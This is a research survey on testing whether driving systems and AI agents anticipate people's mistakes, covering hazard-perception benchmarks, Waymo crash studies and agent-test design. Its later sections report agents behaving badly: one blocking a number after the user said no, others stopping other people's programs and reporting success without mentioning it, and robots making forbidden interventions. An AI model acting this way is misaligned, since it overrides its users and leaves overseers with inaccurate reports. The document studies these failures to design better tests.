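### Whether models respond to the hazard itself

A model could warn at the right moment for the wrong reason, for example because it sees a busy junction and those often appear in accident videos. Ryu and Wallraven looked for signs of this by comparing the models' attention with human gaze. An eye tracker recorded where the 30 drivers looked. For three models whose internal workings are openly available, the researchers calculated how strongly each pixel influenced the answer. They then divided every frame into seven categories, such as vehicles, people, road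 surface and sky, and ranked them by how much attention each received.

InternVL3, the best of the three open models, produced a ranking that agreed less with people's rankings than those rankings agreed with each other. The models' agreement with people was only weakly related to their accuracy. Agreement differed significantly between clips the models judged well and clips they judged badly in only one of six conditions, which involved normal driving.

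This comparison is too coarse to show whether a model used the right clue. At the side road, the waiting car and a parked car next to it both count as vehicles, so a model that relied on the wrong one could match the human ranking perfectly. The two methods also measure different things, since the pixel calculation estimates what affected an answer, while an eye tracker records where someone looked, whether or not it affected anything. The researchers couldn't do the calculation for Gemini 2.5 Flash or o4-mini, the best performers, because outsiders have no access to their internal workings.

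Another approach is to change the video and see whether the answer changes. Luo and colleagues shuffled and reversed the frames in their clips, and the average crash score stayed between 0.65 and 0.68. They conclude that the models rely on static content and don't reason about how events develop. But a clip with one or two frames has almost no order to disturb, so we can't infer much from the experiment about how a model would handle smoother video.

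*Same Clip, Different Moment* has a more convincing version of this idea. The researchers took 207 accident videos and used editing software to erase the road user who caused the danger. As a control, they used the same software to change only that road user's colour. Both versions should have affected the models if they had been reacting to traces of editing, and neither should have made much difference if they had been reacting to the general scene.

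Erasing the road user reduced warnings just before impact by 16 to 62 percentage points, depending on the model. On clips where a check confirmed that the erasure had worked, the reduction was 17 to 77 points. A model that rarely warns can show only a small reduction, so a small reduction doesn't necessarily mean that the model ignored the hazard. Some of the over-cautious models kept warning on cleanly edited clips in which a person saw no danger.

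So the newest models' warnings depend at least partly on the particular road user who causes the danger. This qualifies Zhao and colleagues' conclusion that earlier models respond to how much is happening in a scene without predicting whether it will lead to harm. But erasing a motorcyclist half a second before a crash tests whether a model detects the hazard, and anticipation requires it to detect the precursor. A stricter test would change only which way the driver of the car at the side road is facing. A model that foresees the mistake should give a higher risk when the driver is looking away.

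### What a fair test needs

A fair test needs clips that were not in the model's training data. Pei and colleagues used published clips with official answers, and Runwal and colleagues used a public practice website. The three studies that followed accident videos through time (Ryu and Wallraven's, PaSBench-Video and *Same Clip, Different Moment*) all took some of their footage from DADA, a collection that has been public since 2019. None of these studies shows that a model had learned the clips, and the modest scores suggest that any earlier exposure didn't help much. Exposure would be a bigger concern if a new model suddenly scored 95%.

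Researchers could check for leaks by filming new clips, confirming that people find them as hard as the old ones, and comparing a model's scores on the two sets. A licensing agency could also use its confidential clips if the model's developer agreed not to keep them.

The safe clips must match the hazardous ones in everything except the hazard, including length, camera and type of road. Runwal and colleagues trained a detector to tell damaged roads from undamaged ones. It was almost perfect, but the two sets of pictures came from different cameras and places, and the detector had probably learned to recognise those differences. Edited twins solve much of this problem, and so would filming the same junction many times and keeping the clips in which nobody pulled out.

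The frame rate has to be high enough to show the precursor. At 50 km/h, a car travels almost 14 metres between frames at one frame per second, and a driver's glance over the shoulder can happen entirely between two frames. At six frames per second, the gap is 2.3 metres. If researchers can only afford to use fewer frames, they should show human participants the same frames, as the November study did.

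Response time matters just as much. On the hardware that Runwal and colleagues used, Cosmos-Reason1-7B took about 25 seconds to judge a frame before they optimised the model, and half a second afterwards. A car at 50 km/h would travel nearly 350 metres in 25 seconds and 7 metres in half a second. Zhao and colleagues deliberately removed time pressure to study judgement separately, which is reasonable for research. But a test of whether a warning would be useful should measure the time from the arrival of the last frame to the answer, because a model that recognises a hazard two seconds before impact and takes three seconds to answer gives its warning too late.

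A model's answers should also stay the same when only the form of the question changes. In *Probing the Reliability of Driving VLMs*, Chang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked multiple-choice questions about driving scenes several times, changing the order of the options each time. GPT-4o was right 76% of the time on a single attempt, but it got only 66% of the questions right on every attempt. Some of that drop comes from lucky guesses that didn't repeat. A hazard prediction test for models should therefore shuffle its options and repeat its questions, or use open answers.

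### Whether the human evidence carries over

Even when the test is fair, a model's score is hard to interpret. The evidence for the human tests comes from comparing scores with driving experience and crashes, and a model has no years of driving to compare with its score. Higher scores from newer models wouldn't show that the clips measure anticipation in particular, because newer models are better at most things, including reading instructions and guessing what a tester wants. Looking at individual clips would be more informative. If the clips that novices find hard and experts find easy also separate weak models from strong ones, the test may be measuring something similar in people and models. If models fail on clips that every learner gets right, their scores probably reflect a different skill.

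*It Is Not Seeing the Hazard* (2026) examined a safety score based on CLIP, an older vision-language model that rates how well a picture matches a caption. Researchers can use scores like this to train simulated robots to behave more safely. But the score responded more strongly before a collision when hazards were further away, and showed no detectable response when captions explicitly named collisions. It seemed to depend on the general type of scene. The paper covers only a few simulated environments, but it shows why safer behaviour doesn't prove that a system perceives hazards.

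The most direct evidence would be a link between a model's test score and how it responds when someone nearby makes a mistake. Finding such a link requires many different systems. With 13 models, as in PaSBench-Video, a correlation has to reach about 0.55 to be unlikely to arise by chance, and models from the same family hardly count as separate cases. Researchers who study human drivers have to wait for rare crashes, but developers can put one system through thousands of simulated encounters with careless drivers.

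## Testing what a driving system does before others err

A model can predict that a waiting car will pull out and still not slow down, while driving software that produces no language may slow down in the same situation. Greer, Keskar and colleagues (2026), in *Vision and Language*, point out that most driving benchmarks for language models test descriptions or reasoning, not whether a vehicle brakes, yields or waits. They cite research in which a model gave plausible reasoning but still chose an unsafe path. In one of their experiments, they gave path-planning software a vision-language model's summary of each scene, and the planned paths became no more accurate.

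A test of anticipation therefore also has to record what the car does, especially before the other person makes the mistake.

### Measuring caution

Three measures are particularly useful. The first is the car's speed and position at hazard onset. The second is time to collision, which is how long it would take the car to hit the other road user if nobody changed speed or direction. The third is the hardest braking needed to avoid the collision. If a car is travelling at speed v, is d metres away and takes t seconds to respond, it has to brake at

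v² ÷ 2(d − vt)

to stop in time. Suppose three automated cars are each 25 metres from the side road when the waiting car pulls out.

| Car | Speed at onset | Time to collision at onset | Response time | Braking needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keeps its speed | 50 km/h | 1.8 s | 0.5 s | 5.3 m/s² |
| Keeps its speed but reacts very fast | 50 km/h | 1.8 s | 0.1 s | 4.1 m/s² |
| Eased off beforehand | 40 km/h | 2.3 s | 0.5 s | 3.2 m/s² |

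The second car needs only moderate braking although it anticipated nothing. Only the speed at onset shows that the third car had prepared, and even that isn't conclusive, because the third car might pass every junction at 40 km/h. A tester could check by running the same scene four times, with the waiting driver looking either away from the approaching car or straight at it, and then either pulling out or staying put. The car is using the precursor if it approaches more slowly when the driver is looking away, and is just slow if it approaches at 40 km/h in all four runs.

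Human drivers could provide a comparison. In *Towards Driver Behavior Understanding*, Agarwal, Chen and Dariush (2026) collected 4,691 clips from the San Francisco Bay Area in which something on the road made the driver stop or change path, and labelled whether the pedestrians were looking in 695 scenes. The recordings include the car's speed, so researchers could measure how much drivers slow down for a pedestrian who isn't looking.

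A recording is less useful for testing the automated car itself, because the scene can't respond to what the car does. *CriticalScenes* (2026) warns that a planned path can look reasonable next to a recorded one and still lead to different behaviour when the software has to keep replanning. In a closed-loop test, usually run in a simulator, the system's actions change what happens next.

The results of closed-loop tests of anticipation depend on what triggers the other road user's mistake. If a simulated pedestrian steps out at a fixed time, a car that has slowed down may arrive after the pedestrian has crossed. If the pedestrian instead steps out when the car is 15 metres away, slowing down doesn't prevent the encounter but makes stopping easier. Both designs are reasonable, but their results aren't comparable, so researchers should report which one they used.

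### Replaying fatal crashes

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, published an early test of this kind. In *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2021) started with the 107 fatal crashes recorded in Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017, and could simulate 72 of them. They replaced one of the drivers in each crash with Waymo's system, ran the simulation five times and kept the worst result.

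When the system replaced the driver who had caused the conflict, it avoided all 52 collisions, mostly through ordinary driving such as stopping at red lights and staying in its lane. The 39 simulations in which it replaced the other driver are a better test of how it handles people's mistakes.

| Outcome when Waymo's system replaced the driver who did not cause the conflict | Simulations |
| --- | --- |
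| Avoided the collision without an urgent manoeuvre | 20 |
| Avoided it with hard braking or sharp steering | 12 |
| Collided, but with a lower risk of serious injury | 4 |
| Same collision as before | 3 |

A manoeuvre counted as urgent if the car braked at more than about 4.9 m/s², half the acceleration of gravity, or turned at more than 8.3 degrees per second. The system avoided all ten collisions with pedestrians, nine of whom had crossed without right of way. In the four less severe collisions, another vehicle turned left across the system's path. In the last three, another vehicle hit the system's car from behind.

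The 20 collisions avoided without an urgent manoeuvre are the study's best evidence of anticipation, but there are other explanations. The original driver may have been speeding, in which case a car that kept to the limit would have had more time. The same group notes in a later paper that police had reported many of the drivers involved as impaired. A sober driver with no special foresight would probably have avoided some of these crashes too.

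### Waymo's always attentive driver

In *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2022) compare Waymo's system with a computer model of a human driver who is unimpaired and always has their eyes on the conflict. They call the model NIEON, for "non-impaired, eyes on conflict". Its response time varies with the situation and is based on data from real crashes and near-crashes. The researchers acknowledge that no real person drives this consistently.

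In 16 simulated conflicts, Waymo's system prevented 12 collisions and the model driver prevented 10. The system reduced the risk of serious injury by 93%, compared with 84% for the model driver. The difference of two collisions is weak evidence with so few cases, but the system had the lower injury risk in all 16.

The model driver enters each conflict at the same speed and position as Waymo's car, and only its reaction differs. If the car approaches a junction too fast, so does the model driver. The researchers deliberately designed the model to test only collision avoidance, which is the emergency braking or steering that follows once a conflict develops. They treat conflict avoidance, such as keeping to the speed limit or slowing where something blocks the view, as separate, so the comparison doesn't measure the anticipation that keeps conflicts from developing.

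The choice of cases has the same effect. The 16 conflicts match the 12 collisions that Waymo's system avoided with an urgent manoeuvre and the four it made less severe. The comparison therefore leaves out the 20 cases that needed no urgent manoeuvre, where anticipation could have mattered most.

Waymo also uses the model to help decide whether new software is ready for the road. According to *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022), the software has to do at least as well as the model driver across groups of similar situations. The model driver has an unrealistic advantage because the researchers simulate it braking, swerving left and swerving right, then count only the best outcome, while a real driver has to choose one. This makes it a demanding standard for emergency reactions. Waymo has other tests, but passing this one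 doesn't show that the car would slow down beside a parked van.

### Tests in which other road users make mistakes

Replaying fatal crashes from one place tests a system only on mistakes that have already killed someone there. Newer tests generate mistakes instead. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) describes a driving test in simulated traffic where other drivers make human errors, mostly from inattention. A follow-up, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026), explains that the researchers adjust the rate of each error until the simulated traffic produces the same mix of crash types as real roads.

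This is a good way to decide which mistakes to include, since it gives common ones more weight. However, the 2025 version leaves out runs in which the automated car got stuck. Software faults may have caused some of these failures, but a car can also get stuck because it is too cautious, and excluding those runs would hide that problem.

*Safe2Drive* (Sahu, Panda and colleagues, 2026) tested two research driving models, LEAD and SimLingo, on 100 simulated routes. Ten routes had pedestrians running or standing where they might cross, 15 had people hidden by vehicles or buildings, and the other 75 had roadworks. On Bench2Drive, an established benchmark, LEAD had scored about 95 out of 100 and SimLingo 85. On the new routes, LEAD scored 40 and SimLingo 41.

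| Type of route | Routes | LEAD collided on | SimLingo collided on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pedestrians crossing | 10 | 7 | 5 |
| Hidden people | 15 | 9 | 6 |

One collision shows why a car's speed matters before a hazard appears. A child ran across the road on a stormy night and came into SimLingo's view 0.65 seconds before impact. The car hit the child at 36 km/h. At that speed, a car covers about 6.5 metres in 0.65 seconds but needs about 7 metres to stop, even on a dry road with no reaction time. Braking at once would have made the impact much less severe, but the car could have stopped in time only if it had already been going more slowly. LEAD was going more slowly and had 1.2 seconds, but it alternated between braking and accelerating and hit the child at 21 km/h.

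Sahu and colleagues also lower a model's score if it hits something without having slowed down in the preceding 20 frames. This catches complete failures to respond, but a car that brakes only after the child appears gets the same credit as one that eased off earlier. Their final score also includes a measure of comfort, which needs careful design. In *Comfortably Stuck*, Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026) found an apparent trade-off between driving score and comfort on Bench2Drive. It disappeared when they measured comfort by distance and compared models at the same driving speed. They also found that the benchmark's default controller can replace a model's own steering, so a result may partly reflect the controller's steering instead of the model's.

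*LANTERN* (2026) uses 120 pairs of simulated routes. The routes in each pair have the same layout, but only one contains a hazard. It scores minimum time to collision, anticipation and how quickly the car recovers afterwards, and it counts braking on the safe route as an error. Its main purpose is to test whether a driving model uses warnings sent to it, so a good score may be stronger evidence that the model acts on warnings than that it can anticipate hazards without them.

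### Slowing down for people who are still hidden

To allow for a child behind a van, a planner can assume that someone may be standing just out of sight, and choose a speed from which the car could still stop. If a person could appear d metres ahead, the highest such speed is

v = b × (√(t² + 2d ÷ b) − t)

where t is the response time and b the braking. With braking of 7 m/s², the formula gives these speeds:

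| Distance at which someone could appear | Response time of 1 second | Response time of 0.5 seconds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 m | 40 km/h | 49 km/h |
| 10 m | 24 km/h | 32 km/h |
| 5 m | 14 km/h | 20 km/h |

If a car reacts faster than a person, it can safely pass the same van a little faster, so a tester shouldn't simply compare its speed with a human driver's. But at five metres, even the faster-reacting car has to slow to 20 km/h. The planner can gain some distance by moving the car sideways, away from the van, so that its sensors can detect what is behind the van sooner.

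As with the RSS formulas, someone has to decide where this much caution is worth the delay, and a school at drop-off time is an obvious place.

Another approach is to train a driving model on examples. In *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models*, Luo, Sheng and colleagues (2026) worked with two models that take in camera images and instructions and produce a path for the car. They rebuilt real street scenes in three dimensions, inserted a vehicle that blocked the view, and had an adult or child emerge from behind it. The pedestrian became visible 1.1 to 2 seconds before a collision would occur. Each scene also had a version with the same vehicle but no pedestrian.

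The example driver the models learned from slowed down before the obstruction in both versions, then braked to a stop if a pedestrian appeared and drove on if not. Slowing down is right whether or not someone is there, so only excessive braking counted as an error in the safe version.

After five rounds of training, the share of plans without a collision rose from 26% to 58% for the AutoVLA model and from 39% to 77% for ReCogDrive. The rate of unnecessary braking in the safe twins never exceeded 1.3%. When the researchers left the safe twins out of the training, the collision-free rate reached 94%, but only because the model braked indiscriminately, so that version would have scored highest on a test without safe scenes.

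Luo and colleagues used separate scores for slowing before the pedestrian was visible and braking afterwards. Both models learned to slow down in advance, but their braking once the pedestrian appeared remained limited. A system can therefore be better at preparing for a mistake than at reacting to it, and a collision rate alone wouldn't show this difference.

They then put ReCogDrive in a full-size car. It passed safely in four of five runs after training, compared with one of five before. That is encouraging, but with so few runs the difference could easily be chance. The models also trained on the same type of event as the test. They may have learned to slow down for vehicles that block the view without learning anything about a waiting driver's turned head.

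### Why a good crash record doesn't prove anticipation

Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026) reports the company's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles on public roads, up to June 2026. The analysis found that Waymo's cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have been.

In an earlier version, which covers about 171 million miles up to December 2025, Waymo also put the reduction in injury crashes at 82%, or 544 fewer crashes. These figures imply about 120 crashes where human drivers would have had about 660. Waymo also reported 92% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths, a reduction of 35. The counts include crashes that other people caused.

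This is strong evidence that the cars crash less often, but several things besides anticipation could explain it. Alcohol, fatigue and phones don't impair the software. The cars' sensors cover every direction at once, and the software can brake sooner than a person. It also causes fewer conflicts by following the rules, as in the Chandler simulations.

In their 2021 paper, Scanlon and colleagues describe a method for separating some of these effects. Crashes per mile equal conflicts per mile times the share of conflicts that end in a crash. An 82% reduction in crashes per mile could mean that the cars get into as many conflicts as people do but escape far more of them. It could also mean that they get into 58% fewer conflicts and that the share ending in a crash is 58% lower, since 0.42 × 0.42 is about 0.18. Only the second explanation suggests that the cars prevent conflicts.

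Even a low conflict rate could come from obeying speed limits rather than anticipating mistakes. The most useful data would be the cars' speeds just before other people's mistakes and at the same places when there was no sign of trouble. If Waymo's cars slow down more for a driver who is looking away than for one who is looking at them, they are probably using the precursor. Rates of hard braking would help too, especially for human drivers and automated cars on the same streets. A company could extract all this from its driving logs without waiting for more crashes.

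The record also averages over very different situations. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (November 2026) reported that NHTSA had opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. A stopped school bus is one of the clearest signs that a child may cross, so a car that responds badly to one has a specific weakness, whatever its overall record.

### The collision near a Santa Monica school

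On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car with nobody inside hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. According to Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), she suddenly came out from behind a tall SUV, and the car detected her as soon as she began to emerge. It braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting her. Waymo estimates from its model that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph.

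Waymo's account doesn't mention the school, but two federal agencies describe the surroundings in more detail. The National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), says the collision happened at about 8:30 a.m. The car had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school and turned left into the next street. Five vehicles were queuing in the oncoming lane. The girl got out of the fifth and ran across the road between it and the SUV in front. The speed limit there was 25 mph, but a 15 mph zone had ended about 40 feet (12 metres) earlier.

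NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) lists other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. The agency opened its investigation to find out whether the car had used "appropriate caution" given the school, the time of day and the children. Waymo's comparison doesn't test this kind of anticipation, because the published method starts the model driver at the speed the automated car had chosen. The 14 mph figure is therefore for an attentive person who was also driving past the queue at 17 mph.

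A rough calculation shows how much Waymo's car gained by reacting faster than the model driver. If both brake equally hard, at 7 m/s², the car takes 3.6 metres to slow from 17 to 6 mph, and the model driver takes 1.3 metres to slow from 17 to 14 mph. The model driver therefore starts braking 2.3 metres, or about 0.3 seconds, later.

If the girl had appeared at the same distance from Waymo's car when it was going 15 mph, the limit in the zone it had just left, the car would have stopped in 3.2 metres, before reaching her. The human driver, reacting 0.3 seconds later, would also have stopped in time from just under 12 mph. The two speeds don't depend on the braking figure of 7 m/s², as long as both brake equally hard. A slower car would also have given the girl more time to get across. She came from the car's left and it hit her near its right headlight, so she had probably already crossed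 most of its width.

The girl may have given no warning that a driver could see, but the surroundings gave good reason to slow down before she came into view, as the refuse truck did in the German case. Parents in a queue outside a school often let their children out early, and a child who is late may run. The SUV blocked the view of the gap. A careful driver might have passed the queue at 10 or 12 mph, kept as far to the right as possible and watched the gaps between vehicles.

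Waymo's car may still have shown some anticipation, since it was travelling 8 mph below the limit. That could be because of the school or because it had just turned the corner. Its speed on the same street on a Sunday morning would help to settle this. A normal speed of 17 mph there would mean it made no allowance for the school run, while 25 mph would mean it did slow down, but not enough. The NTSB had not yet determined a probable cause when it published its account in March 2026.

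### What the law expects of a careful driver

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to publish safety principles for automated vehicles. The principles must aim for vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and for safer roads overall. The Act doesn't specify how such a driver approaches a school, so that detail depends on the principles and on how officials test vehicles against them. In 2025, the government said it planned to have the full system in place in the second half of 2027.

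The UN regulation on automated lane-keeping, which applies mainly to motorways, is more specific. It uses a computer model of a competent driver to decide which collisions a system should be able to avoid. When another car cuts in, the modelled driver takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. The 0.4 seconds start only after the other car has begun to move sideways, so the model reacts to hazards but doesn't use precursors. A later amendment added a second model that can brake gently before the situation becomes critical.

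Kusano and colleagues quote similar wording from a draft international standard, which suggests that an automated system should prevent any accident that a model of a "competent and careful human driver" could prevent. In Santa Monica, the modeled driver can avoid the girl after choosing to approach at 12 mph, but not if the model starts with the car already doing 17 mph. Choosing a suitable speed is a large part of being careful, so a regulator should let the modeled driver choose the approach speed. That speed could be based on recordings of driving examiners passing the same school at drop-off time, when no child runs out.

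## Building such a test for agents in homes, workplaces and shared software

People also make foreseeable mistakes in kitchens, on assembly lines and in company databases, where AI agents are beginning to work alongside them. A test of whether an agent anticipates those mistakes follows much the same steps as one for drivers, but the designer needs new material for each step.

Suppose Eva, a database administrator, has two similar windows open, one for a test database and one for the live database that customers use. Her task is to delete old records from the test database, but she has just come back from a phone call and is about to run the deletion in the live one. An agent assisting her team can read the activity log up to that moment.

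| Step | In the database example |
| --- | --- |
| List common errors from incident records | Running a command in the wrong database |
| Find their precursors | Similar windows, an interruption, a switch of window without a check |
| Cut the record before the error | The log stops when Eva has typed the deletion but not run it |
| Pair each case with a safe twin | The same log, but her task is to delete records from the live database |
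| Ask for a forecast | The agent says what it expects to happen next |
| Let the agent act | In a copy of the system, it can message Eva, make a backup or do nothing |
| Score the result | How early it warned, whether it named the right mistake, how often it interfered with a twin |

Incident records leave out most mistakes that somebody caught in time. *Losing and Reclaiming Control* (2026) looked at 30 public incidents in which people supervised AI coding agents, the reverse of Eva's situation. In 16, the person noticed the problem only after damage had occurred, and no report described anyone noticing before the action began. But people who stop an agent in time have little reason to write about it. A company's incident reports probably have the same gap, so a designer should also look for near misses, such as commands that people undid within a minute.

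Safety standards and insurance data can help where incident records are thin. *Look Before You Jump In* (Chang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used them to list 57 types of household hazard for a robot test. The final test kept 17, leaving out hazards that a robot couldn't cause or the simulator couldn't show, such as gas leaks. A test built this way covers hazards that are easy to simulate, which may not be the most common ones.

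The twins need the most thought. If every twin showed Eva deleting records in the test window, a one-line program that warned about any deletion in the live database would get a perfect score. At least half the twins should therefore show her deleting records in the live database because her task calls for it, so that the agent has to compare her actions with her goal.

What the test measures depends on where the log stops. If it stops after Eva has typed the command in the wrong window, the conflict is already visible, so this point corresponds to hazard onset. Stopping it earlier, just after she clicks on the live window, tests whether the agent can use the phone call and the similar windows as precursors. The log also has to start early enough to include them. *Towards Evaluating Proactive Risk Awareness of Multimodal Language Models* (2025) tested 36 models on short image sequences and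 logs, and its logs usually had only four to eight entries.

It also helps to know whether Eva would have noticed the mistake herself, because a warning adds little if she usually spots the wrong window before she presses Enter. *When to Intervene?* (2026) labels 1,259 records of AI agents at work, marking where each error started, the first sign that the agent had recognised it, and whether the agent recovered. The same labels would suit recordings of people.

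### Scoring the agent

Suppose the agent sees 40 logs that lead to a deletion in the wrong database and 40 matched logs that end safely. It warns in 34 of the first group and 10 of the second, so its hit rate is 0.85 and its false-alarm rate is 0.25.

d′ = z(0.85) − z(0.25) = 1.04 + 0.67 = 1.71

c = −½(1.04 − 0.67) = −0.18

The agent distinguishes the two kinds of log fairly well and is slightly too quick to warn. With only 40 logs of each kind, a rough 95% interval for d′ runs from 1.1 to 2.3. The interval for c includes zero, so the tendency to warn could be due to chance.

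Mistakes are as common as correct deletions in the test, but they are rarer at work. If Eva's team makes 200 deletions a year and two are in the wrong window, an agent with the same warning rates would flag about 1.7 of the two mistakes and about 50 of the 198 correct deletions. Only one warning in 30 would be right. The real proportion should be higher, because most deletions look less like mistakes than the twins do, but the designer has to check this on ordinary logs.

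Some studies use "false-alarm rate" for a different quantity. *PRISM* (2026) reports 23% for an assistant trained to intervene more selectively, compared with 50% for an earlier one. Each figure is 100% minus the assistant's precision, so it is the share of the assistant's interventions that were unwarranted. On this measure, Eva's agent would also score 23% in the test (10 of its 44 warnings), but 97% over the year at work.

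To score earliness, the designer can play the log through and divide the time between Eva's click on the live window and the deletion into five bands, as in the British driving test. A warning that arrives too late for her to read should score zero. The agent must also name the right mistake, since a warning that the deletion might run slowly would not help her.

### Helping without taking over

The agent's best response is to tell Eva briefly that this window shows the live database while the task mentions the test one, and ask whether she wants to continue. If the team has given it permission, the agent can also back up the affected records while she reads, but copying a large live database could slow it down for customers.

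The agent would overstep its role if it closed Eva's session, ran the deletion in the test database for her or reported her to her manager. It may have misunderstood what she wants, and nobody has given it the authority to do any of these things. A scoring scheme can build on *HALO* (Pei, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which sorts an agent's responses into four levels: observing, drawing the user's attention to something, preparing help that has no outside effects, and carrying out an action. The best level is the one that suits the evidence and the agent's authority, which isn't necessarily the highest.

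The Learned Hand inequality, B < P × L, shows why the level matters so much. After a warning, the chance that Eva is in the wrong window is about 3.3% (1.7 ÷ 51). If answering a question takes her ten seconds, asking is worthwhile as long as the mistake would be worse than losing about five minutes of her time, and losing customer records would be far worse than that. If the agent instead locked the database and delayed her by half an hour, the mistake would have to be at least as bad as losing 15 hours of her time for the lock to be worthwhile.

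A team could also set a rule that holds every large deletion in the live database until the person confirms it. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) tried a similar rule on AI agents that tended to damage correct work when a user wrongly accused them of a mistake. The system blocked irreversible actions until the agent cited evidence or the user confirmed a second time, which reduced over-correction by about 72%. A fixed rule like this needs no foresight, so it makes a good baseline. An agent that does no better than a confirmation box isn't worth installing, though people learn to click through such boxes.

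The test should continue after Eva answers. *KnowU-Bench* (2026), a test of phone agents, describes an agent that received a message from someone giving a new number. The agent asked the user whether to act and was told no, but it still marked the sender as spam and blocked the number. Testers also need to check the system's own records. In *ClashBench* (2026), agents on shared computers stopped other people's programs to finish their own task, then reported success without mentioning it. Asking the agents not to affect existing work reduced this interference by only six or seven percentage points.

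The survey *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) recommends measuring the burden on users as well, including how often an agent interrupts them and how long they take to get back to work.

### Robots in the home

*HomeLoop* (ElMallah, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models in a simulated house with a robot, cameras and connected devices. A smoke alarm can go off because of an overheating pan, a fire, a resident cooking or a faulty sensor, so the tasks work much like safe twins. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 61.9% over 20 tasks. Of the 122 failed attempts, 42 included a forbidden intervention and 16 lacked a required one.

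The table shows how often each model turned off the stove or the water after an alarm. The delays are in simulated time, which stops while the model is thinking.

| Model | Real emergencies (of 6) | Harmless or faulty alarms (of 8) | Median delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | 6 | 8 | 0.5 s |
| GPT-6 Luna | 6 | 8 | 0.6 s |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 2 | 6 | 6 | 0.7 s |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 6 | 5 | 22.7 s |
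| Qwen3.5-9B | 6 | 6 | 24.8 s |
| Gemma 4 31B | 4 | 1 | 16.9 s |

The two GPT-6 models intervened every time, whatever the cause. They had time to look first, since the overheating pan doesn't catch fire until 170 seconds after the alarm, and the three slower models always looked through a camera before they turned anything off. Always intervening would be defensible if a pan could burst into flames at any moment, because a spoiled meal is much less serious than a fire.

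Gemma seemed the most restrained, but in seven of the eight other homes where the researchers tried it, it turned off the stove while a resident was cooking. Safe twins from a single house or company can therefore make an agent look more careful than it is.

HomeLoop mostly tests reaction, because an alarm starts many of its tasks. In one task without an alarm, the agent was supposed to lock up after the resident went out, but no model did. Even there, the agent only had to deal with something a person had left undone.

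The test by Chang and colleagues concerns harm that the robot itself would cause by following an instruction, such as closing a microwave door on a cat. When the researchers asked directly about risk, ten of the twelve models with a language interface recognised more than 87% of the hazardous instructions. When the same models controlled the robot, only two refused in more than 70% of attempts. In about half of the harmful attempts, the model never mentioned the victim or the hazard. These results are a strong reason for a new test to let the agent act without first asking it whether anything is wrong, although they don't measure foresight of human error. Older household tests described in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) also focus on the robot's own conduct.

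In *Towards Safer Mobile Agents*, Taniguchi, Saito and Hashimoto (2026) showed models still pictures taken from cars and mobile robots, with people, animals or objects added using image-editing software. The models had to choose between going left, right or straight on. People were right 77% of the time and seven small open models 41%, compared with 33% for guessing. This tests reactions to a visible obstacle. *HomeSafeBench* (2025) comes closer to testing environmental precursors, because its agents search a home for things that could hurt the people living there, but nobody in it is about to make a particular mistake.

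### Software that people and agents share

In *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), both the user and the agent can change the shared system. An AI model plays a customer whose phone has stopped working properly, and the agent has to talk the customer through the repair. The agents, all 2025 models, had a success rate about 20 percentage points lower when they had to guide the customer than when they operated everything themselves.

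The test measures guidance and reaction, because the simulated customer acts mainly when the agent asks. The customer made errors in 16% of the phone-repair conversations, but these were unintended faults in the simulation. A designer could adapt the test to measure anticipation by programming the customer to make typical mistakes after signs that the agent could have noticed. For example, a customer who has confused two settings might be about to reset the phone instead of restarting it. *Mis-prompt* (2025) tests whether models notice errors already present in a request, so it too measures reaction.

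HALO comes closest of these software tests to testing anticipation. Its agents see a person's emails, calendar entries and other events up to a set time, can look up more information, and then decide whether to help. The cases include risks that haven't yet led to harm, though many involve a missing document or a useful opportunity instead of a mistake. Twenty annotators judged 8,000 responses from ten models. The best model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, gave an acceptable response 73% of the time.

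Among the rejected responses, 61% came too early or did too much. That share depends partly on where the researchers stopped the record, since more early cut-offs give an agent more chances to be premature. The two best models only observed in about 30% of cases. Qwen3.8-27B almost never held back. It would have got a perfect score on a test that counted only missed warnings, because it was never marked down for failing to help, but only 55% of its responses were acceptable.

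### Predicting a person's next mistake

Two studies from the University of Bonn directly test whether a system can anticipate human error. The first, *TRAFA* (Mokhtar, Doorenbos and colleagues, 2026), tested this with 20 people, who had to stack seven coloured blocks in an order they had seen for one second. A camera tracked their hands, and software forecast where they would be over the next second. The system warned people if they were about to add the wrong block to the stack.

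With these early warnings, people completed 65% of trials without a mistake, compared with 15% when the warning came after the mistake and 12.5% with no warnings. This measure favors early warnings, because a warning that follows a mistake can't make the trial mistake-free. A fairer measure is the number of changes needed to correct the final sequence, which was 2.06 with late warnings and 0.74 with early ones. People received about the same number of warnings in both cases.

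The second study, *TanCRAFT* (2026), used a puzzle whose pieces people could place in any order, so the system couldn't check moves against a fixed sequence. The system predicted 77% of the 96 mistakes at least 0.44 seconds ahead, and 45% of its warnings were right. These figures imply about 90 false warnings over 402 correct placements. If each false warning belonged to a different placement, the false-alarm rate was 22% and d′ was about 1.5, close to the invented agent in the database example. In a trial, 20 new people averaged 4.9 mistakes per puzzle without warnings, 1.95 with late warnings and 0.9 with early ones.

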